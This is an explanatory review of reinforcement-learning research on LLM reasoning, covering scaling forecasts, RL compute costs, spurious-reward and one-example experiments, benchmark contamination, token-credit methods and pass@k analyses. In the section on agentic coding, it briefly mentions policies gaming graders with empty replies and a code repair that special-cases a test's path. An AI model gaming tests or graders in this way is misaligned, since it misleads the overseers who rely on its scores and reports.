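Their main test was a 100,000 GPU-hour run with their combined recipe, ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. This also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000. Three repetitions of a shorter ScaleRL run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between recipes could be due to chance.

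The method gives a stable fit only when the first 1,500 GPU-hours are left out, and its forecasts work only for recipes that remain stable. A smooth curve does not show whether a run will later collapse. The 1,000 test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions. In runs with small batches, accuracy on the test questions kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled, so a good forecast for these questions can miss a problem on others.

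Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curve on such outside benchmarks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, once on math questions and once on math and code. They fitted the S-curve and also a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C / C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Training then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Predictions were reliable for math benchmarks but less so for coding and planning.

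The two formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, though only the S-curve has a ceiling. After that, the math run stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the run with math and code leveled off as the S-curve predicts. So until a run has visibly begun to level off, its data are little help in estimating where the ceiling is or whether the run can reach it. The ceilings in the ScaleRL study are more credible because many of its runs were long enough to begin leveling off.

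### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one thing at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits. Two changes to the update made a large difference. Replacing DAPO's rule with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling, which agrees with Song and colleagues' ranking of the same methods. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

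Leaving groups with identical marks out of the batch average also raised the ceiling, as did retiring questions once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. So did three changes that cost more compute:

- **Longer answers.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final accuracy.
- **Larger batches.** These also started more slowly and ended higher.
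- **A larger model.** Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best accuracy with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

Other choices mattered much less than the arguments about them suggest. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. This is some of the best evidence on whether to remove the division, the disputed half of the Dr. GRPO correction, and it suggests that the choice matters little. With a fixed number of rollouts per batch, using 8 or 32 per question also made almost no difference.

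Khatri and colleagues then started from the complete ScaleRL recipe, changed one component at a time back to its basic version, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even the 32-bit layer, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the basic recipe, made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again with Scout.

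These results make sense if several components fix the same weakness. CISPO tolerates noisy probability ratios and the 32-bit layer reduces that noise, so either one alone removes most of the damage and adding the other helps little. An ingredient's effect then depends on what else is in the recipe, which is a reason to distrust claims that one trick explains the success of a model like R1, even when an experiment on a simpler recipe supports them.

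### Reinforcement learning overtakes pretraining

ScaleRL's longest run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, though on newer processors. Both are small by the standards of late 2026. Lambert compares three models in his December lecture:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
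| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | roughly 4 times |

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection AI. Its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million rollouts, nearly 20 times as many as R1-Zero's training. The run used about 50 times as many GPU-hours as R1's, on much faster processors.

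The American company Thinking Machines Lab published how long it pretrained Inkling 2 Small but not how many GPUs it used, so the model's ratio relies on Lambert's estimate of the pretraining GPU-hours. The ratio is high partly because pretraining took so little compute. The model's reinforcement learning took only about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's.

Lambert points out that GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a GPU can load a set of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. In a rollout, the model has to generate the text one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU loads the parameters again, does relatively little arithmetic with them and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Processing many rollouts together applies each load to more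 tokens, but the batch shrinks as the short answers finish, and a few very long ones can leave a machine half idle.

The system's design also causes waiting. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the system into a generator that writes rollouts, an environment that scores them and a trainer that updates the model. If the environment needs ten minutes to run a project's tests, the generator and trainer may sit idle. Much of ScaleRL's speed came from reducing this idle time. Its generators keep writing while the trainer works, and switch to the new parameters mid-rollout.

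As an invented example, suppose that GPUs reach 40% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning. Inkling's ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining, which is 4 in GPU-hours, would then be 1 in calculations, and Beam's ratio of 1.7 would be about 0.4. It is therefore safe to say that reinforcement learning now takes more GPU time than pretraining, and so costs more, but it doesn't necessarily take more calculations.

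Lambert shows a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing capacity. From early 2024 to the end of 2026, the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The estimate covers experiments as well as the training of released models, and its figures for the later quarters are projections.

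### Longer tasks and a grader for the approach

Training tasks have changed as runs have grown. R1-Zero mostly answered exam-style questions in a single reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, in which the model acts as an agent that edits files and runs programs.

The company varied the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and returns their output. It also varied the method of shortening the history when a task became too long for the context. A model trained with only one harness may learn habits that fail in another, so this variety should make skills easier to transfer.

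For many tasks, the reward depended only partly on passing the tests. A second AI agent also graded how the model had approached the problem. Such a grader can mark down a repair that passes by treating the test's exact path as a special case, as one repair in Rajan's audit did. It can also reward good habits that no test measures, such as checking the result before finishing.

This reward is not purely verifiable. Because the grader is a model, a policy may learn to exploit it, as other policies learned to get high scores from judges with empty replies. Requiring the tests to pass as well would limit the damage, but Thinking Machines Lab does not explain how it combined the tests with the grader.

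The company says that Inkling 2 Small follows instructions better than its predecessor and verifies its work without being asked. It scored 72.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 77.0% for the competing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It is plausible that the grader improved the model's habits, but the company credits improvements at every step of training, and its announcement has no results for a version trained on tests alone.

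### A run for $4.71

In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. Renting the card for that long cost $4.71. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics. The 8,552 training questions came from the harder levels of MATH, and the update rule was Dr. GRPO.

The difficulty was memory. Standard training of a model this size needs about 113 GiB for the parameters and the optimizer, which turns gradients into updates. PocketRL needs 18 GiB. The optimizer's running averages of past gradients take up half of the standard total. PocketRL compresses these by keeping only a limited number of directions for each layer. It chooses directions that are prominent in the layer's inputs, because the gradient tends to lie along them. In a test on a smaller model, 128 such directions kept 45%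 of the gradient's squared size, while 128 random ones kept 7%.

The other saving comes from storing parameters as 16-bit numbers. Normally, rounding would erase the small updates typical of reinforcement learning. Near 0.02, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0001 apart, while a typical update is a few millionths. PocketRL therefore stores each parameter's rounding error in four extra bits and adds it to the next update, so small changes build up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit number. Without these bits, the smaller model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 61% instead of 69%.

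Chung and Du compared the result with models that other groups had trained from the same base. They estimated the costs themselves:

| Model | Average on six math tests | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.4% | none |
| RePO-Zero | 38.3% | $54 |
| Same code without compressed gradients | 40.1% | $46 |
| PocketRL | 43.0% | $4.71 |
| Oat-Zero | 45.0% | $112 |
| ExGRPO | 45.2% | $944 |

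The training cost little, but the size of the improvement depends partly on how the model's answers were sampled. Training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 30.2% to 79.9% when tokens were sampled at random from the model's probabilities. The untrained model already scored 50.0% when the program always took the most likely token, so about 20 of the 50 points could be gained without training, by sampling less randomly.

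R1-Zero cost about 43,000 times as much as the PocketRL run and scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.9% for PocketRL's 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger starting model narrows the gap cheaply. Training Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, for 100 steps on four of the same cards cost $23.53 and raised its AIME score from 25.8% to 51.1%.

As with R1, the $4.71 price covers only the final run. Chung and Du gave an AI agent the goal of training a competitive 7-billion-parameter model on one card. The agent found both memory-saving methods and wrote the first version of the code, and Chung and Du then repeated and extended its experiments. The price excludes the agent's search, their own trial runs, and the pretraining that taught the model mathematics.

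## Controlled experiments: changing the reward, the questions or the credited tokens

Repeating R1-Zero with one part of the training changed was too expensive for DeepSeek, but researchers can run such experiments at a smaller scale. They have replaced the reward, cut the training set to a single question and limited the update to some of the tokens. In the best-known result, a Qwen model improved at math almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers. Most other models did not improve this way, and changing the prompt could also produce much of the Qwen gain.

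### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the gains:

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
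| Wrong answer | it matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts anything at all in an answer box | 13.8 |

On the 2024 AIME, the run that rewarded correct answers gained 15.3 points, and the runs with wrong-answer, random and format rewards each gained about 10. Rewarding correct answers had a much clearer advantage on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the training data of all these models ended. The other rewards changed the score on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

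Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but had no notable gain from the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points from the informative rewards. Random and wrong-answer rewards generally left the scores of Llama and OLMo models unchanged or lowered them, so these models needed an informative reward to improve.

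### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues explain the difference by what each model already did before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no interpreter to run it. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the output "10.816653826391969" itself and then answered $3\sqrt{13}$. The made-up output is correct to 14 decimal places. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28% of the time. (One table in the paper gives 35% for the second figure, but that doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.)

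Training under the weak and spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. With random rewards, it eventually reached 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain from random rewards. With rewards for correct answers, the use of code also rose at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

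To test whether the habit of solving problems with Python causes the gains, Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B open every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reward withheld from any solution that contained the word "python". The format reward then no longer helped. The wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 but less well on harder tests, and the correct-answer reward still worked. The habit therefore accounts for the format result but only part of the others. Training also reduces repetition, which may also contribute to the gains.

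The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was more accurate without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%), though it wrote code in 92% of its solutions. Rewards that helped this model moved it away from code, and questions on which it switched from code to words accounted for 94% of its average gain. In both models, training mostly made the model favor one of two approaches it already had.

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers helps because many of them are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. This reward also encourages correct formatting, because a rollout has to produce a readable final answer to match the rewarded one.

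### Why random marks might have a direction

Random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO compares each rollout with the group average and a coin flip is as likely to penalize a given solution as to reinforce it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. It soon stops updates from raising a rare token's probability further, while still allowing updates that lower it. But a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit is above 1. Tokens that are already likely can therefore become even more likely, including those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses to begin a Python program.

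One study tested the role of clipping in training with random rewards by removing it in three ways. With clipping, both accuracy and the use of code rose. Without it, there was no reliable gain in 650 steps. But two of the three methods avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third switched clipping off directly, and some random seeds then produced large gains by chance.

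In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary term contributed at least 17 times as much to the update as clipping did. Clipping made the model more certain of its choices, but greater certainty did not reliably make it more accurate. Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper.

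Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of the training questions. When they trained a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, using random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated when they trained it on harder questions.

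Their theory measures how much advantage random marks take away from right answers. If $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are right, the average loss is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 rollouts, the average loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Strong models therefore lose less, which may explain why their scores fluctuate less. But the formula also gives the total advantage that right answers would receive from correct marks. Random marks remove all of that advantage on average, for any $n$, so the theory does not explain why any model should improve.

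The Llama result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned mainly to finish within the 8,192 tokens Chen and colleagues allowed for each answer. Its starting score of 65.6% is suspiciously low, since DeepSeek reported 89.1% on MATH-500 for the same model. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward runs did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. More than one group has seen the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but nobody has convincingly explained it.

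### Marks that are wrong some of the time

A coin flip is the extreme case of a noisy verifier, so it is the right baseline for experiments that set the share of wrong marks. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the run with 30% errors improved on the coin-flip run by about 79% as much as the run with 5% errors did. Training still tolerated noise well, but much less well than the small drop in the coding score suggests.

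Tolerance for reward errors may also vary with the model. The Llama model that Gupta and Joshi cite collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped. If a Qwen model gains 21 points from random rewards, then a Qwen run that withstands a 30% error rate is weak evidence of how accurate another model's verifier needs to be.

### A low starting score

The gains in the table also depend on how Shao and colleagues prompted the untrained model. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, to about 69%. That is within two points of the score after 300 steps of training with random rewards. The paper describes one such prompt, made of lorem ipsum filler text.

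Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study described below. They compared the starting scores in these papers with Qwen's official figures and a standardized evaluation. Most of the starting scores were much too low, and in several papers the trained model scored worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the reported gains without changing the model.

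However, their comparison combines numbers from different test setups. A more generous setup might have raised the trained models' scores as well, and the only way to find out is to run both versions of each model under the same conditions. They do establish that the size of these gains is unreliable. Even the random-reward study's own figures changed. Lambert, who worked on the study, gave the gain from random rewards as 15.8 points and that from correct answers as 24.6 in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published in his newsletter Interconnects.

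The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers raised the score 29.1 points above the untrained model's but only 7.7 points above the random-reward run's. The 7.7-point difference is the better estimate of how much the verifier's marks contributed.

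### Training on a single question

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues changed the questions instead of the reward, filling every batch with copies of the same math problem. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched the result of training on about 1,200 questions. The training text still varied because the model wrote its own solution each time, and the verifier marked each one.

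The most informative control rewarded only the format of the answer. The run trained on one question beat it by 8.6 points on MATH-500, so about 29 points of that run's 37.6-point gain needed no information about which answers were right. One question also can't cover the algebra, geometry and number theory that MATH-500 tests. The model must already have had nearly all of the knowledge it needed, and training made the model use it more often.

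Shao and colleagues repeated the one-question experiment on ten models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points, 3.1 fewer than with the full dataset and 4.6 more than with random rewards. With few exceptions, models outside the Qwen family gained nothing.

This was not an entirely fair test of the method. Shao and colleagues used the same question for every model, although Wang and colleagues advise choosing one to suit each model. They also left out an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that keeps the policy from becoming too certain. The bonus matters when training on a single question because the model soon solves it every time, and a group of answers that all get the same mark produces no update. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the repeat reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while Wang and colleagues' released model scored 71.2%. Some of the failures on Llama and OLMo may therefore come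 from the setup, but the repeat does show that training on one question does not work for every model.

### Test questions the model had already seen

Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, checked this by giving models the first 60% of a benchmark question and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. On questions published after Qwen2.5 came out, the Qwen model failed too.

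This is good evidence of a leak, because a capable model might guess how a math problem is likely to continue, but not the exact wording and numbers of hundreds of them. However, a model that can reproduce a question may not remember its solution, and the test alone can't show how much of any gain came from memory.

In the second part of their study, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions and computes their values, so that the models could not have seen the questions before. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on these questions with several kinds of reward, including one assigned at random and an inverted one that gave 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The models improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

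Training with random rewards does not improve a model's arithmetic. This doesn't show that the MATH-500 gains under random rewards came from memorized solutions, because arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways. A habit that helps on competition problems, such as setting them up in Python, may be of little use for evaluating a long expression.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on familiar benchmarks may reflect something between memory and skill. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, but stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story. In the Interconnects article, Lambert suggests that the training data may have included benchmark questions with the numbers changed. A model trained that way would have learned a method for each type of question instead of an answer, but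 would still have an unfair advantage on the test.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the network layers through which training with spurious rewards brings out memorized answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A question that the model solved by switching to Python would also count as leaked, so the method partly assumes the memorization it is meant to explain.

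Chen and colleagues, on the other hand, think leaked questions can't explain the gains, because their fine-tuned Llama model gained and the possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The second result shows that a leak is not enough by itself. The first is weaker, since they also write that the Llama model's base and teacher were both contaminated with MATH-500. (The completion test found little sign of this in the Llama base.)

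These findings weaken any result that relies on a Qwen2.5 model's gain on an old benchmark. PocketRL used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so its large gain on MATH-500 is poor evidence of how much mathematics the model learned. Its comparison with uncompressed training is more reliable, because leaked test questions would have helped both versions. Dr. GRPO's main finding was about the length of wrong answers, so it hardly depends on whether the questions had leaked.

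Other results mostly hold up. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a contest held after its pretraining data cutoff. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers and almost nothing when rewarded at random, as expected if the gain depended on accurate rewards. Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal arithmetic and measured failures that neither a leak nor a low starting score would produce.

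### Crediting the uncertain tokens

A third group of experiments keeps the questions and the rewards the same but, unlike GRPO, doesn't credit every token equally. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) updated the model only on the tokens where it had been most uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each.

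"Beyond the 80/20 Rule" restricted the update to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Qwen3-8B did about as well as with the full update. Qwen3-32B did better, by 7.7 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 on the 2025 one, or about two and three more problems out of 30. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

Training can leave out four fifths of the tokens without hurting performance because the ordinary update hardly changes the probabilities of tokens the model was already sure of. Leaving those tokens out therefore removes little signal, and possibly some noise.

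Yu, Li and colleagues (2027), in *ERPO*, tried to show more directly that uncertain tokens matter. They took 50 problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had solved, replaced one token in a solution with a random one and let the model continue from there. Accuracy fell further when the replaced token was among the 5% with the highest entropy than among the 5% with the lowest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the model would not have chosen a random token. The statistical test also treats 2,460 trials as independent, although they come from only 50 problems. Their training method, which gives uncertain tokens extra weight, clearly beat GRPO at 3 billion parameters but only roughly matched it at 1.5 and 7 billion.

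Rare tokens may be the ones that matter. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO gradually eliminates unlikely but useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps" by penalizing them in failed answers. A general bonus for uncertainty made training collapse even sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost". Their remedy protects unlikely tokens only in answers with a negative advantage, and excludes tokens so unlikely that they look like noise. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 60.2% on five math benchmarks, 2.7 points more than earlier methods, including the 80/20 rule.

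### Six and a half points and longer answers

In November 2026 a group at PayPal tried a simpler measure of uncertainty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. A gap of 0.9 or more gives a score $h$ of 0, a gap of 0.3 or less gives 1, and the score changes evenly in between. A token's advantage is then

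$$A_t = A\,\frac{w_t}{\bar{w}}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 4^{h_t} & \text{if } A > 0, \\ 4^{-h_t} & \text{if } A < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer and $\bar{w}$ is the average weight of its tokens. Dividing by $\bar{w}$ keeps the average advantage per token at $A$. For an answer with three tokens, the multiples of $A$ are:

| Gap | Score | Answer with positive advantage | Answer with negative advantage |
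|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.43 |

Close calls therefore get most of the credit for a success and least of the blame for a failure.

Liu and colleagues compared this method, MCPO, with GRPO on MiniCPM5-2B-Base, a small model from outside the Qwen family, using five random selections of 2,048 training problems. MCPO scored higher in all five comparisons. It averaged 35.95% over six math benchmarks, compared with 29.40% for GRPO, a gain of 6.55 points (95% interval 4.1 to 9.0). On Qwen3-4B-Base, MCPO scored higher in all three comparisons, by 4.75 points on average, but three comparisons are too few to rule out chance.

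This comparison is more careful than most in the field, though the five repetitions varied only the training problems and not the other sources of randomness. It also doesn't establish why MCPO scored higher. MCPO's models wrote answers averaging 3,275 tokens, compared with 1,208 for GRPO, and accuracy was closely correlated with answer length across all ten MiniCPM runs. MCPO's lead was largest against two GRPO runs with very short answers, of 652 and 831 tokens, but the average gain is still 5.2 points without them.

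Longer answers could be a side effect that helps by itself, in which case any method that lengthened GRPO's answers would do as well. The method could also work by lengthening answers. If close calls are often the points where a new line of reasoning begins, penalizing them less in failed answers keeps the model from stopping early. Huang and colleagues' method also protects unlikely tokens in failed answers. If longer answers are part of how the method works, comparing answers of equal length would remove part of the real effect along with the confound.

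A better test would assign the scores $h$ to tokens at random. If random scores worked equally well, it would not matter which tokens got the credit. Liu and colleagues list this test among the controls they did not run, along with a comparison against entropy and a run of their own training code with the new weights switched off. That last control is needed because the GRPO runs used a slightly different program.

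### From small runs to large ones

Nearly all of these experiments are tiny by current standards. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took about a day on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. R1-Zero took about 500 times as many, and Beam's reinforcement learning about 37,000 times as many. In his article, Lambert accepts that much small-scale work on RLVR has been partly about formatting, but he expects runs with far more compute to teach behavior that the base model does not have.

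Short runs probably exaggerate the importance of habits the model already had. A model takes only a few dozen steps to switch to Python or start putting its answer in a box, and after that the change brings no further gain. In Shao and colleagues' runs, most of the improvement from spurious rewards came within the first 50 steps, except with random rewards, which were slower. Later improvements in a run of 10,000 steps have to come from something else. When correct answers were rewarded, the use of code rose and then fell, which may be an early sign of this.

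Rankings of methods also change easily. Khatri and colleagues saw recipes that led early fall behind later. MCPO's lead comes from 200 steps of training a small set of added parameters, with the original weights fixed. The 80/20 results suggest a more lasting advantage, since the benefit grew with model size, but they come from one model family.

The warning about controls does apply to large runs, because a benchmark score can rise for the same reasons, unrelated to the accuracy of the reward, in a run of any size. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report a random-reward version of R1-Zero. A full run would have cost another $202,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed, but a run of 300 steps, as in *Spurious Rewards*, would have cost less than $6,000.

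## Before-and-after comparisons: new abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes a model solve more problems on the first attempt. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. To find out which, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training. On familiar math tests, the original model usually solves as many problems as the trained one within a few hundred attempts at each, but it doesn't on synthetic problems slightly harder than anything in pretraining.

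### Many attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts (its pass@1) has a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>64</sup> ≈ 0.999 of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64). Training that raises the success rate to 90% multiplies pass@1 by nine but leaves pass@64 almost unchanged. A higher pass@1 therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve the problem before training.

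The trained model can even fall behind. Suppose a test has two problems, and training helps with the easier one at the expense of the harder one:

| | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| One attempt, after training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 64 attempts, before training | 99.9% | 73% | 86% |
| 64 attempts, after training | 100% | 6% | 53% |

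Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no right answer. With four answers, one of them right, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting $c/n$ = 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.44, and this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was right and 0 otherwise, so the last point on a pass@k curve can depend on one lucky sample per problem.

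### What counts as new

Researchers use "new ability" in different senses. In the strictest sense, an ability is new only if the base model gives every correct solution a probability of zero. Such zeros hardly ever occur, and no experiment could detect one.

Most before-and-after studies call a problem newly solvable if the base model fails in a set number of attempts, say, 256, and the trained model succeeds. Others test whether the model can solve problems that need longer chains of steps than any in its pretraining text, which requires knowing what that text contained. A few count a large rise in single-attempt accuracy as new behavior. This is the weakest standard, since a base model that succeeds 10% of the time can already solve the problem.

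### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the practical limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For math, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, to versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the 2024 AIME.

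The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of undergraduate math and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The same reversal occurred in programming and in math problems with pictures, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

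The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a published sample of programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 afterward, including only one it had not solved before.

Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions about the same average probability per token as the likelier of its own solutions. This is weak evidence, because an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a few that the base model would rarely produce.

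They concluded that the reasoning abilities of RLVR models "remain bounded by those of their base models". But a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by fine-tuning it on R1's solutions, stayed above its base model along the whole curve. R1 had itself learned partly through reinforcement learning, so this comparison is better evidence about small runs on small models than about reinforcement learning in general.

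### Guesses, repetition and saturated tests

At large $k$, a model may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

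These checks are small, and at least one published example is less sound than it looks. In a problem about residents who own four kinds of things, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where it should have 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The programming results are better evidence against guessing, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

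The easier benchmarks leave little room for improvement. The 7-billion-parameter base model already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 with 256 attempts per problem, which left only 19 problems unsolved.

A third objection is that the runs were too short for new abilities to develop. Yue and colleagues followed one run on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and their figures suggest that length alone would not have helped:

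| Training steps | Training questions, pass@1 | New questions, pass@1 | New questions, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The run had only 2,000 training questions and used 128 per step, so by step 450 the model had trained on each one about 29 times. Most of the gain on new questions came in the first 150 steps, and most of the decline at pass@256 came later. A comparison of six algorithms apparently stopped at step 150, and one of them, Reinforce++, scored 69.7% at pass@256, slightly above the base model. Much of the decline may therefore come from repeating the same questions.

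### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) develop this explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They start from the slope of the pass@k formula:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1 - (1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

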